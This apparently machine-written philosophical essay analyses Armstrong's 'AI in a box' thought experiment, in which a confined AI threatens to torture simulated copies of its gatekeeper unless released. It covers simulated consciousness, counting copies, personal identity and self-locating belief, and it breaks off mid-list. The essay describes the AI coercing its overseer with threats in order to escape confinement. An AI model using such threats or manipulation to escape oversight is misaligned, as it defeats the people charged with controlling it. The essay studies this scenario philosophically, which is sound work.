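# Whether a gatekeeper should refuse to release an AI that threatens to torture simulated people

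## The threat and its two forms

In February 2010, the artificial intelligence (AI) safety researcher Stuart Armstrong posted a thought experiment to a discussion forum. A confined AI tells the one person who can release it that, unless it is let out, it will simulate millions of copies of that person and torture them. It then asks how sure the person is of not being one of the copies. Whether the person should refuse depends on older questions in philosophy: whether a simulated mind can suffer, what makes someone the same person as a copy, how to form beliefs about which of several indistinguishable people one is, how to choose when others are reasoning exactly as one does, and whether it is right or wise to give in to threats.

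A confined AI, often called an "AI in a box", is a system cut off from the world except for one narrow channel, usually a text terminal. Its builders confine it so that they can question it without giving it power to act. The gatekeeper is the person who can release it. The setting comes from a role-play that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, first ran in 2002. One person played the AI and another played the gatekeeper, and the AI player tried to persuade the gatekeeper by text to release the AI.

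Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, defines simulations as systems that someone designs and creates to model other processes. A weather model, for example, simulates the atmosphere. Armstrong's AI would model a human being in enough detail that the model has experiences of its own. A copy is a simulated person whose experiences and memories match the gatekeeper's up to the moment of choice. The original is the flesh-and-blood gatekeeper, whose choice can actually release the AI. Armstrong assumes that the copies are conscious. Saad leaves open whether computers could ever run conscious minds, but he lists the use of simulations to make threats among the ways simulation could cause a catastrophe.

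Two more notions, credence and expected value, come from the theory of rational choice. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks a tossed coin is as likely to land heads as tails has a credence of 0.5 in heads. Most credences concern what the world is like, but some, which philosophers call self-locating, concern one's own position in it. A man who wakes in a hotel with the floor plan in his hand may know everything about the building and still not know which room he is in. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the credence that it will come about. A bet with one chance in ten of losing $50, and no other consequence, has an expected loss of $5.

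### Armstrong's exchange

The gatekeeper in the story is named Dave. His first conversation with the AI lasted a few seconds, and he has just finished a second, longer one without releasing it. As he gets up to leave, the AI puts a last argument on the screen.

The AI begins with a plain threat. If Dave does not let it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him inside itself and torture each of them for a thousand subjective years. A subjective year is a year as the copy experiences it, however little time passes outside. If "several million" means three million, the copies would endure three billion subjective years of torture in total.

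While Dave is thinking about this, the AI adds that it will start every copy in the situation he was in five minutes ago and take it through everything he has lived through since. Each copy will therefore remember Dave's life as its own, believe that it is standing in front of a terminal, read the same threat and face the same decision. The AI will start torturing a copy only if that copy refuses to release it.

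The AI then asks, "How certain are you, Dave, that you're really outside the box right now?" The story ends before Dave answers.

Armstrong later added a line asking readers to also consider the case in which Dave knows, from the principles of its design, that the AI is trustworthy. This rules out the easiest reply, that the AI is bluffing. Some readers found the addition hard to reconcile with the rest of the scenario, since a machine that threatens mass torture seems untrustworthy. But a perfectly honest agent can still be cruel, so the two are consistent if trustworthiness means only that the AI makes no false statements and keeps its word.

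### Who suffers, and for whose refusal

The AI makes one threat in its opening statement and a different one in its later additions, and a response that answers one may not answer the other.

In its opening statement, the AI threatens to torture the copies if Dave, the original, refuses to release it. As in any hostage-taking, Dave knows who he is, can see what the AI wants, and is under pressure only because he cares about the hostages. Let N be the number of copies, T the badness of one copy's torture, L the badness of releasing the AI, and p Dave's credence that the AI's claims are true. If Dave counts a copy's suffering like anyone else's, the expected badness of refusing is p × N × T, compared with L for releasing the AI. Suppose, for illustration, that N is three million, p is 0.01, and T is one unit of badness. The expected badness of refusing is then 30,000 units, so refusing is the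 better choice only if Dave thinks releasing the AI would be worse than the torture of 30,000 people. If he gives the copies no moral weight, the expected badness of refusing is zero, and the threat gives him no reason to release the AI.

The later additions turn this into a threat to the gatekeeper: you may yourself be a copy, and the AI will torture any copy that refuses. Dave no longer needs to care about anybody else to feel the pressure. He only needs to care about himself and to be unsure where he is. What follows from his answer depends on who he is:

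| Who is answering | Agrees to release the AI | Refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The original | The AI goes free | The AI stays confined, and the original comes to no harm |
| A copy | Nothing changes outside the simulation, and the AI does not torture the copy | Nothing changes outside the simulation, and the AI tortures the copy |

The number of copies, N, affects the two threats differently. In the threat to the copies, doubling N doubles the expected harm from refusing. In the threat to the gatekeeper, N may change how likely Dave should think it is that he is a copy. His own expected suffering if he refuses is his credence that he is a copy multiplied by T, so it can never exceed T, however many copies the AI makes. This limits what a selfish gatekeeper can lose, but a gatekeeper who cares about every copy feels pressure from both threats.

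The threats also differ in whose refusal sets off the torture. Under the threat to the copies, the AI tortures them if the original refuses, whereas under the threat to the gatekeeper, it tortures each copy only if that copy refuses. Under this second threat, if the original refused but every copy agreed through some accident in the simulation, nobody would be tortured under the AI's stated terms. The original's refusal therefore does not itself cause any torture, but it is strong evidence that the copies will refuse too, since they share his memories and habits of thought. Much of the later disagreement about the case is about whether a rational chooser should count that evidence as a reason to comply.

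On a literal reading of Armstrong's wording, however, the AI would create the copies only if Dave refuses, so the original Dave's refusal would help bring them into existence. Whether the copies are tortured would still depend on what they themselves decide.

A similar split appears in Newcomb's problem, a much older puzzle about prediction. A chooser may take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the chooser to leave the open one. Suppose the predictor works by simulating the chooser. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) points out that the simulated chooser's decision settles whether the predictor puts the million in the box, while the real chooser decides after the box has been filled or left empty. Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing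 Machine* (2013), describes the "flesh-and-blood you" and the simulated version as two entities, apart in space and time, that are "tethered together" and share common interests. In Armstrong's story, the choices of the original and the copy are still linked, and neither can tell from the inside which of the two he is, but their interests differ. The original has every reason to keep a dangerous AI confined, while a copy that thinks only of itself has every reason to say yes, because its answer doesn't release the AI and spares it a thousand years of pain.

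Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) makes the move from one threat to the other explicit. He credits Armstrong with the idea and calls it "simulation capture". In his version, the AI claims to be running a million conscious copies of the gatekeeper and threatens to torture them, and the gatekeeper says he doesn't much care about copies of himself. The AI replies that it made the copies five minutes ago, that all of them and the one real gatekeeper are hearing this same message, and asks how probable it is that he is the real one. This removes the complication in Armstrong's wording, because the copies already exist whatever the original decides. Alexander concludes that, if the AI is telling the truth, the gatekeeper is most likely a copy, and that all million and one versions, including the real one, will probably want to do as the AI says.

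That conclusion needs two further premises. One is that someone who knows he is among a million and one indistinguishable people should think himself equally likely to be any of them. The philosopher Adam Elga had already defended this rule, using a similar threat against a villain called Dr. Evil. The other premise is that the gatekeeper cares more about the danger to himself than the danger to the world. Someone could accept the odds and still refuse because he thinks one person's torture, even his own, is a smaller evil than what the AI would do once free.

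### What the story leaves open

Armstrong's story runs to a few lines, and several points on which a gatekeeper's answer might depend are missing from it.

The AI says that it will start torturing a copy only after that copy has decided, but it does not say how the copies' time relates to Dave's. A fast enough computer could run five minutes of simulated experience in a fraction of a second, and could finish a thousand subjective years before the original Dave has typed his reply. One reader suggested that the AI might tell the original that by the time he decides, it will already have tortured or spared his copies. Another reader argued that Dave can't be a copy because no copies exist yet, since the AI says that it *will* create them if he refuses and is still waiting for his answer. But a copy would read the same sentence and wrongly reach the same conclusion.

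The story also leaves open whether shutting down the machine would end the torture. If the copies run only on the computer in front of the original, and he cuts the power quickly enough, they are not tortured for the full thousand years. But the AI could threaten to carry out the torture later, on other hardware, if it ever escapes another way. A shutdown would then protect the copies only if it destroyed the AI permanently. If the person reaching for the switch is a copy, the switch is part of the simulation, and the AI can treat the attempt as a refusal.

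Armstrong's AI also doesn't say what will happen to a copy that agrees to release it. One reader guessed that the AI would stop running such copies to save computing power. *When to take one box, when to take two* makes a similar assumption about Newcomb's problem, where the simulated chooser presumably ceases to exist soon after choosing. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation* adds a reward. The AI keeps those who open the box in endless euphoria and torments those who refuse for eternity. The selfish case for compliance is strongest in that version. If the AI deletes copies that agree, a copy must weigh torture against death, and most people would still agree. If the AI might torture the obedient copies as well, a copy gains nothing by agreeing.

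The Vice article also changes who is simulated. Its AI has created a trillion simulated beings who remember lives of their own, which need not match the gatekeeper's. Armstrong's copies share all of Dave's memories, so Dave can't use his memories to tell whether he is one of them. In the Vice version, a gatekeeper could at least ask whether his own life looks like one an AI would make up.

### How readers answered

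Many of those who replied to Armstrong said they would shut the AI down at once, but for different reasons. Some expected a shutdown to end or prevent the torture, which holds only for the original, and only if the copies depend on the machine in the room. Others reasoned that an AI willing to make such a threat must be hostile, so releasing it would be a disaster for everyone. On that reasoning, the answer depends on how large L is compared with the suffering of the copies. Yudkowsky replied that he would always press the reset button, and that an AI able to simulate him would know this and see no point in threatening him. His argument depends on what the AI can predict about the gatekeeper and whether it acts on those predictions.

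One reader answered "Don't care" to each of the AI's first two statements. This fully answers the threat to the copies if simulated people have no claim on his concern. It does not answer the AI's closing question, because a man who cares nothing for his copies will still care whether he is one. He answered that question differently, arguing that an AI capable of emulating him should know that the attempt would end with him destroying it.

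Few said they would comply. One who did wrote that if he knew the AI had the necessary computing power, he would let it out, taking great care not to press the wrong button by mistake and suffer for it. He assumed the AI would keep its side of the bargain. Others doubted this, since an AI that tortures people to get its way might well torture or kill the gatekeeper and everyone else after its release.

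Another reader saw no dilemma. He reasoned that he may as well refuse, because he cannot let the AI out if he is inside the box, and the AI cannot torture him if he is outside. Both premises are true, but the argument ignores the one case that gives the threat its force, in which a simulated copy refuses and the AI tortures it for refusing. To save the argument, the reader would have to show that the AI has no motive to punish a copy that could never have freed it.

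## Whether the copies would suffer, and whether they are the gatekeeper

Armstrong assumes in his story that the copies would be conscious, but a real gatekeeper could not. If simulated people feel nothing, the AI cannot make the copies suffer, and the gatekeeper need not fear that he is one himself. If they do feel, he still has to work out how many sufferers several million identical copies count as, and whether harming them would harm him.

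### Pain in a simulated mind

The main argument that a simulated person could feel pain comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. On this view, pain is whatever state typically results from bodily damage and causes distress and efforts to escape. In humans, the activity of nerve cells fills this role, but anything else that filled it would also be pain. A complete simulation of Dave's brain would contain states that affect one another as his do, so it would be in pain whenever his brain would.

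The philosopher David Chalmers supports this conclusion with a thought experiment, which *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) recounts. Surgeons replace the neurons of a man called Joe, one at a time, with silicon chips that turn the same inputs into the same outputs. Joe's behaviour never changes, including what he says about what he sees. If silicon could not support experience, his experience would have to vanish at a single replacement or fade gradually. It is hard to believe that one chip could end his experience. If it faded gradually, Joe would see a tepid pink, sincerely report a bright red and never notice the error, even though he is rational and paying attention. Chalmers concludes that Joe's experience most likely stays as it was.

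The philosopher John Searle imagined the same operation with a different result. The patient finds his field of vision shrinking and wants to cry out that he is going blind, but hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. But the patient's silent panic would have no counterpart in his brain, since every chip does exactly what the old neuron did. Bostrom makes a better objection to Chalmers, arguing that experience could fade in amount without changing in quality, so Joe would have less and less of the same vivid red, with nothing to notice.

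Searle also gave the best-known reason for thinking that a program could never be conscious. He argued in 1980 that brains produce consciousness through their particular biology, and that simulating a brain no more produces consciousness than simulating a rainstorm makes anyone wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has more recently defended a biological view that is more specific about what a computer lacks. He argues that the brain's basic task is to keep a living body going by predicting and regulating its internal state, and that feelings are bound up with that regulation. Dave's copies might have simulated hearts and blood, but the computer running them would have no metabolism to maintain.

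Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, reply that the rainstorm comparison confuses two kinds of simulation. A climate model represents a storm only because people read its numbers as pressures and wind speeds. A model of a brain that depended on interpretation in the same way would create no mind. But a machine's physical states might affect one another as the brain's states do, and respond in matching ways if disturbed, whether or not anybody interprets them. Such a machine is conscious if consciousness depends on that organisation, even if its builders call it a simulation, but it may not be if consciousness depends on metabolism or some other chemical process. Kanai and Ma acknowledge that their argument is therefore conditional. It does show that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulated brain must explain what is missing. Seth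 has offered an explanation, whereas Searle never said precisely which powers of the brain he meant.

This reply also doesn't support the idea that every imitation of Dave would suffer. A huge table listing his answer to every possible message could pass for him at a terminal, but it would have none of the internal mechanisms that Kanai and Ma think are likely to matter for consciousness. An AI trying only to predict Dave's answer might not need to create anyone who feels.

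Integrated information theory, first proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives another reason to deny that the copies feel. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system constrain one another's past and future states as a whole, beyond what the parts do separately. It therefore depends on the machine's physical causal structure, not the program it runs. An ordinary computer carries out stored instructions on the same circuits whether it is simulating a brain or calculating a payroll. Kanai and Ma cite 2024 work by Findlay and colleagues, who argued that, on this theory, such a computer could reproduce everything another system does without having the same experience.

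Chalmers's story about Joe doesn't settle this dispute. After the operation, Joe has a network of chips with the same connections as his old neurons, and a supporter of integrated information theory could agree that he is still conscious. Millions of copies running as programs on ordinary processors would have no such network. To extend the conclusion about Joe to the copies, the functionalist has to show that the physical layout of the hardware doesn't matter, which the theory's supporters dispute. The AI could in principle meet their objection by building brain-like hardware, but while it is confined it presumably has to use the machine it already has.

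Dave could not find out who is right by questioning a copy, because an accurate copy would plead and describe its pain just as he would, whether or not it felt anything. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, think detailed emulations may be decades away, if they are feasible at all.

Many specialists nevertheless think digital consciousness is possible. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise in February and March 2025. The respondents gave a median probability of 90% that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle, and they judged brain simulations the most likely kind to have it. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresented people who already found digital minds plausible or important.

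A broader group was less confident. For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers, though not all of them answered every question. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems are conscious, and 27% rejected it or leaned against it. Functionalism was the most popular theory of consciousness, but only 33% favoured it. The two surveys are not directly comparable, because a future AI system need not resemble a brain. A philosopher could think that brain simulations would be conscious but doubt that other machines would be.

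Armstrong's assurance that the AI is trustworthy is of limited help here, because an honest AI could still be wrong about whether its copies feel anything. Dave's credence that the AI's claims are true, p, therefore has to allow for doubt about whether the AI is running the copies and treating them as it says, and about whether such copies can feel. If, for illustration, he gives the first a credence of 0.02 and the second 0.5, then p is 0.01 and, with three million copies, the expected badness of refusing is 30,000 units, as before. If he lowers the 0.5 to 0.05, it is still 3,000. To bring it below the badness of one person's torture, he would have to put the chance that the copies feel at less than one in 60,000, which would be hard to justify when opinion is so divided.

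Doubt about simulated consciousness affects the threat to the gatekeeper in another way, because Dave knows that he is conscious. If simulated people feel nothing, then Dave, who feels afraid, must be the original. A copy without experience might type out the same argument, but no conscious person would be mistaken. A gatekeeper who was certain that only living things can feel could therefore dismiss both forms of the threat, but one who gave that view a credence of 0.7 could not, because he would still have a credence of 0.3 in views on which a frightened person might be a copy.

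Dave could be wrong either way about whether the copies can suffer. Clancy, in *Attribution and Actualisation of Consciousness in AI*, argues that people who wrongly believe machines are conscious may give them care and resources needed by beings who can suffer, while those who wrongly deny it may inflict immense suffering without knowing. If Dave releases the AI to save copies that feel nothing, he causes the harm L without helping anyone. If he wrongly assumes the copies feel nothing, he ignores the torture of millions, although refusing could still be right if L is large enough. Clancy also points out that companies can profit from machines that merely seem conscious. Armstrong's AI has a similar motive, since its threat works as long as Dave believes the copies would suffer.

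If the copies do feel, it is hard to see why their suffering should count for less than Dave's, since they would have his memories, attachments and hopes. Bradley and Saad make a similar point with a fictional emulation called Emma, whose makers erase her memories, deceive her about whether she has reached the real world, and put her through stress and fear. They argue that this would be deeply wrong, and that deception and destruction are wrongs in addition to suffering. By that standard, the AI would wrong every copy before torturing any of them, because each one is deceived into believing he is in a real room. It would also wrong the copies that agree to release it if it then deleted them.

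### How many victims identical copies make

Suppose that simulated people can feel pain, and that the AI runs three million identical simulations of Dave being tortured. In his paper, Bostrom asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences or one. He calls the first view Duplication and the second Unification. Under Unification, the brains share a single experience, and making another identical brain adds nothing to it. The AI's three million runs therefore contain three million experiences of torture if Duplication is true, but only one if Unification is true.

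Bostrom defends Duplication. He imagines someone deciding whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy would add no pain, so pain would be no reason against making it. He also finds it hard to believe that torturing someone could be less wrong because a brain in exactly the same state exists elsewhere. The universe may also be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably occurs somewhere, whatever anyone does. If Unification were true as well, nobody could cause pain, because every pain would exist anyway.

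He also argues that Unification would make it difficult to learn from observation. In an infinite universe, faulty instruments will give some observers almost any reading for the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Scientists trust the usual reading of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero because, if it is correct, far more observers get that reading than get, say, 3.1. But if identical experiences count only once, this difference disappears, because each possible experience of reading 2.7 and each possible experience of reading 3.1 would count once, whatever the true temperature was.

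The only published defence of Unification that Bostrom found was by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. In his thought experiment, two identical brains lie at opposite ends of an operating table and receive the same inputs. A surgeon swaps matching parts of the two brains, one small part at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you began as one of the brains, you seem to have ended up at the other end of the table, yet there was no moment at which you moved. Zuboff concludes that you must have been at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that the story raises a puzzle about where a person goes, but that there are two brains at every stage and nothing prevents each from having its own experience.

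Here is what the two views imply for the AI's threat, with p at 0.01 and the torture of one copy counted as one unit of badness:

| How the AI tortures three million copies | Expected badness if Duplication is true | Expected badness if Unification is true |
|---|---|---|
| All in exactly the same way | 30,000 | 0.01 |
| Half in one way, half in another | 30,000 | 0.02 |
| Each in a slightly different way | 30,000 | 30,000 |

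The bottom row shows that Unification gives little protection. Armstrong's AI promises to match the copies to Dave only up to the moment of choice, so it could then give each copy a slightly different sequence of sensations, and the three million experiences would no longer be identical. Even if it kept the copies alike, a gatekeeper who thought Unification nine times as likely as Duplication would still expect about 3,000 units of badness from refusing, because of the one in ten chance that every run counts separately.

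Bostrom notes that counting experiences is separate from counting people, and that two people might share one experience. This gives a supporter of Unification another reason to take the threat seriously. If three million people share one agony, all of them are still in agony, and how bad this is may depend on the number of people in pain, not only on the number of pains.

Someone could also accept Duplication and still deny that extra copies matter much. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai describes a world that exists as 100 identical simulations, whose operators are running out of money. They can shut down 99 and keep one for certain, or gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing every one. The expected number of survivors is one either way, so someone who adds up the value of each copy should be indifferent. Dai would rather keep one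 for certain, and expects most people would agree. He takes this as a sign that extra copies add little value as long as one survives, but says he does not know how to reconcile this intuition with utilitarianism, which adds up the good of each individual.

One reader suggested that a dislike of risk could explain the preference just as well. A version of the case with suffering would separate the two explanations. Suppose all 100 simulations contain the same person in agony, and the operators can either leave one running for certain or take a gamble with a 1% chance that all 100 continue and a 99% chance that none do. Someone who thinks extra copies hardly matter should take the gamble, since it almost certainly ends the agony. Someone who dislikes risk should prefer to leave one running rather than risk leaving all 100 in agony. We can't tell from Dai's example which option people would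 choose.

The existence of other copies is a further reason not to apply an intuition about survival to torture. Aaronson, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, asks what it would mean to murder an AI if thousands of copies of its code remained on other servers. Destroying one copy may do less harm than killing a person who has no copies, because a surviving copy can carry on the lost one's projects and relationships. But another copy's existence does not relieve the pain of the one the AI is torturing.

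It may also be unclear how many copies the AI is running. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires running one conscious mind. An engineer slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, creating two halves that carry the same signals, and then pulls the halves apart. Bostrom thinks the second mind appears when the insulation goes in, because from then on each half could respond to a different input without affecting the other. If the insulation lets signals through some of the time, the halves are only partly independent, and he concludes that there may be a fractional number of experiences, such as 1.78. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes this kind of slicing among the challenges to digital consciousness, since some people find it absurd that dividing a wire could create a second mind.

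Other recent work is also uncertain about how many subjects a system contains. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *Counting Subjects*, argue that the number of conscious subjects in a system can be indeterminate. Shiller (2025) considers a cluster of processors doing many computations at once. He finds it coherent to think that the cluster could hold many interwoven minds, or that it could hold at most one, and he sees no clear way to decide. If a cluster could hold at most one mind, the AI would need a separate cluster for every copy. Leonard Dung discusses the same difficulty for AI suffering in general, where all the agents running on one model might count as a single subject, or every conversation might count as a separate one.

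A forum post, *the ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds*, describes a more radical response, the "Ignore-Copies" view. On this view, the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter morally. But a number can be vague without being meaningless. Geographers may disagree about how many mountains the Alps contain and still agree that there is more than one. If the AI ran each copy on its own computer, with no connection between them, it would be hard to say that the number of copies was unclear.

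How bad each copy's torture would be may depend on whether its length is measured in subjective time or clock time. A fast computer might run the thousand subjective years in an hour. Mogensen notes in *Welfare and felt duration* that digital people might experience far more subjective time than clock time, and asks how this should affect judgements of welfare. If only clock time mattered, three million copies would suffer for a total of three million hours, or about 342 years, instead of three billion years. That view would greatly reduce the threat, but it is hard to accept, because a copy on a fast machine would have the same thoughts and sensations, in the same order, as a copy on a slow one, and could not tell how fast the machine was running.

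### Whether a copy is the gatekeeper

People who hear the AI's threat often say it would be torturing "them". Whether this is true depends on what makes someone the same person over time. The best-known thought experiment about this comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller steps into a booth on Earth, where a scanner records the state of every cell in his body and destroys the body. A machine on Mars uses the record to build a replica out of new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the booth and feels that he has just arrived. Some people think the traveller has made a fast journey, and others think he has died and someone else has taken his place.

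Parfit then supposes that the scanner leaves the traveller's body intact. The traveller walks out of the booth on Earth and talks to his replica on Mars over a video link. He learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within a few days, while the replica will go on with his life. This makes it much harder to say that the traveller is the man on Mars, because he is standing on Earth looking at the replica. Dave is in a similar position, except that his replicas are simulated and there are millions of them.

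Saying that every copy is Dave also creates a logical problem. If two copies are both Dave, they are the same person. But the AI might torture one and spare the other, and the same person cannot both suffer and escape the same torture. *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) discusses how critics use this problem to argue that nobody could survive as an upload, a simulation of their own brain. They argue that if one upload could be you, then several could, and since you can't be several people, even a single upload would not be you.

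On psychological accounts of identity, a later person is the same as an earlier one if overlapping chains of memory, intention and character connect them. Every copy is connected in this way to Dave as he was five minutes ago, when the AI's version of events branches off from his, but so is the man in the room. Many defenders of these accounts therefore add that the chain must not branch, and if it does, none of the copies is Dave. Oddly, this implies that if Dave had died five minutes ago and the AI had made only one copy, that copy would have been Dave, but if it had made two, neither would have been, even though the second would have changed nothing about the first one's body or mind.

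Bodily accounts avoid this oddity. On these accounts, Dave is a particular living organism or brain, and no simulation is that organism or brain, however many there are. Bernard Williams supported this kind of account in 1970 with an example about torture. Someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, but that he will first replace your memories with another person's. Most people would still be afraid, which suggests that they expect to go wherever their bodies go. If Williams is right, the original Dave has no reason to expect the copies' pain to be his own. A copy would be wrong about nearly everything he thinks he remembers. He never went to school or built an AI, because he has existed only since the AI began running him.

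David Lewis proposed a third account in 1976, which counts both branches as survivors. He thought of a person as a series of stages spread out over time. Two people can share their early stages, just as two highways can share a stretch of road before they separate. On this account, if the AI makes three million copies, three million and one people were sharing Dave's body until five minutes ago. The original and every copy lived through Dave's childhood, but they are all different people because their later stages differ.

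All three accounts therefore agree that when Dave makes his choice, he is a different person from every copy. They disagree about the past and about whether a copy's memories are of the copy's own life. The timing of the copying matters more on Lewis's account. If the AI instead threatened to copy Dave just after he refuses and torture those copies, the people sharing his body when he refused would include some who were about to suffer. If he thought "I am going to be tortured" at that moment, the thought would be true of them.

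Parfit instead argued from these cases that psychological connection, not identity, is what matters when people care about their own futures. On his view, the traveller on Earth should think of his replica's life as about as good as ordinary survival, even if the replica is not strictly him. The traveller will lose the few days since the scan, but a person who takes a drug that erases memories of the past few days loses the same thing and does not think of it as death.

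Parfit's view, which can comfort a dying traveller, makes the AI's threat worse. If psychological connection gives Dave reason to welcome a copy's happiness as he welcomes his own, it gives him equal reason to dread a copy's torture. If a selfish gatekeeper cares about everyone who continues his psychology as he cares about himself, every copy adds to his expected loss, which is no longer limited to T. With three million copies and p at 0.01, a selfish gatekeeper who accepted Parfit's view would have as strong a reason to give in as an altruist who counted each copy as a stranger.

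Philosophers have not settled on any of these accounts. The table below shows the PhilPapers figures on the main questions, with other answers in the last column. Rows may not add up to 100 because respondents could endorse more than one answer.

| Question | Answers accepted or leaned towards | Other |
|---|---|---|
| What does personal identity consist in? (1,615 answers) | Psychological view 44%, biological view 19%, further-fact view 15% | 32% |
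| Is a teletransporter that uses new matter survival or death? (1,575 answers) | Survival 35%, death 40% | 26% |
| Is replacing a brain with a digital emulation survival or death? (1,016 answers) | Survival 27%, death 54% | 19% |

On the further-fact view, identity depends on something beyond any physical or psychological connection, such as a soul. A smaller share of respondents expected to survive uploading than teletransportation. Some of them may have doubted that a digital emulation would be conscious, whereas the replica on Mars has an ordinary human brain. The comparison is rough because fewer people answered the question about uploading. Neither question mentions a surviving original, and a philosopher who thinks he would survive uploading could still deny that the copies are Dave while Dave is alive in the room.

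### What depends on the answer

If the copies are other people, a gatekeeper who releases the AI to protect them is acting altruistically, and a selfish gatekeeper can ignore the threat to them. If they are in some sense him, or continue him in the way that Parfit thinks matters, even a selfish gatekeeper has a reason to protect them. For a utilitarian, a copy's pain is equally bad whoever the copy is.

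Whether the copies are Dave could matter more on other moral views. Many people think a person may accept great suffering himself to prevent a disaster, but may not make someone else suffer to prevent it. If the copies are Dave, refusing looks more like self-sacrifice. If they are other people, he needs a reason for letting the AI torture them, even though they share his values and might well agree with his choice.

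The threat to the gatekeeper doesn't depend on any of this. Suppose two strangers with total amnesia wake up in identical hospital rooms, and each finds a note saying that the surgeon will operate without anaesthetic on the patient in Room 2. Each is afraid because he doesn't know which room he is in, even though neither thinks he is the same person as the other.

The person at the terminal remembers being Dave and calls himself Dave, but a copy would do the same. He doesn't know whether the body he feels is Dave's or part of a simulation, and he can't work this out from a theory of personal identity. Someone who holds a bodily account might object that Dave could never be a copy. That is true, but the person at the terminal still wouldn't know whether he is Dave.

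## How likely the gatekeeper is to be one of the copies

The gatekeeper cannot rule out being one of the copies, so he has to decide how likely it is. If his credence is one in a billion, he can ignore the possibility, but if it is 0.999, he should expect to be tortured if he refuses. The right figure depends on how he should divide his credence among people whose experiences are exactly like his, and on what he should believe when he isn't sure the others exist.

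### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

Six years before Armstrong's post, Elga imagined a similar threat in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004). Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth with a bomb. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which has built a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory and put a duplicate of him, called Dup, inside. Dup's experiences are indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's at every moment, so both are now reading the message. If Dup acts in the next ten minutes as though he were deactivating the battlestation and surrendering, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

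Dr. Evil faces the same threat as a gatekeeper with a single copy, except that the people threatening him are trying to save the world. Before the message arrived, he might have resolved to stay certain of who he was. A duplicate would share that certainty and, through bad luck, be wrong.

Elga argues that Dr. Evil can't stay certain of who he is once he has read the message, and compares him with a man called O'Leary, who spends the night locked in the trunk of his car. O'Leary knows he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, by which time he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes at 1:00 he remembers no earlier waking, but he can't infer the time from this, because he would remember none at 2:00 either. Similarly, Dr. Evil and Dup both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind. Dr. Evil can trust these memories as a record of Dr. Evil's childhood and still doubt that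 the childhood was his own.

Under Elga's indifference principle, situations in the same world that feel exactly alike deserve equal credence. A world here is a complete way things could be, including the past and future, and a situation is one person's position in it at one time. O'Leary should therefore have a credence of 0.5 that it is 1:00, and Dr. Evil should have a credence of 0.5 that he is Dr. Evil. Because the principle covers the whole of history, it also applies to copies of the gatekeeper that the AI has yet to make. Similarly, O'Leary should take seriously at 1:00 that he is having his later waking, even though it is still in the future.

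The restriction to a single world matters because without it, you would have to give equal credence to your ordinary view of your life and to the hypothesis that you are a brain in a vat having exactly the same experiences, which Elga calls absurd. The vat belongs to a different possible world, and you can reasonably think that world very unlikely. You can't dismiss the hypothesis that way if you believe the vats exist in your own world. Elga repeats the philosopher Hartry Field's story about a maintenance man who is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labeled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If the man is confident that many of the brains feel just as he does, he should think he is probably one of them.

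If Dave knows that the AI has made N copies, there are N + 1 situations that feel like his, and his credence that he is a copy should be N/(N + 1). With three million copies, he has one chance in 3,000,001 of being the original. Doubts about how many subjects a given set of computers contains hardly affect this credence, although they mattered a lot for the threat to the copies. Raising N from one million to two million only moves his credence from 99.9999% to 99.99995%.

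How closely the copies resemble the gatekeeper matters much more. The principle does not apply to the trillion simulated people in the Vice article, because their memories need not match his. If each of Dave's copies had slightly different memories, only one person in the world would have exactly the memories Dave has now. His worry would be that this person is simulated rather than flesh and blood. Those two possibilities are different worlds, so the principle would not require him to divide his credence equally between them.

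Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, shows that even the phrase "feel exactly alike" needs a careful definition. He imagines a student, Dakota, and 999 duplicates in a ring of a thousand coloured cells, where nobody could tell any cell's colour from the next one's. If Dakota thought she was equally likely to be in either of any two neighbouring cells, she would have to think she was as likely to be in the red cell as in the green one, even though she is looking at a green wall. Weatherson suggests a repair on Elga's behalf: count two situations as alike only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same set of situations.

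### Elga's argument for equal credence

Many people find it obvious that Dr. Evil should divide his credence equally, but Elga also argues for it, using the case of a man called Al who knows in advance what researchers will do to him.

In the case Elga calls Duplication, the researchers make a duplicate of Al while he sleeps, and in the morning the two wake in states that neither could tell apart. In Toss and Duplication, the researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads, and they make the duplicate however it lands. The coin has nothing to do with who anyone is, so Al's credence that he is Al should be the same in both cases. Elga then makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes in Toss and Duplication:

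1. His credence in heads should be 10%.
2. His credence in heads, on the supposition that he is Al, should be 10%.
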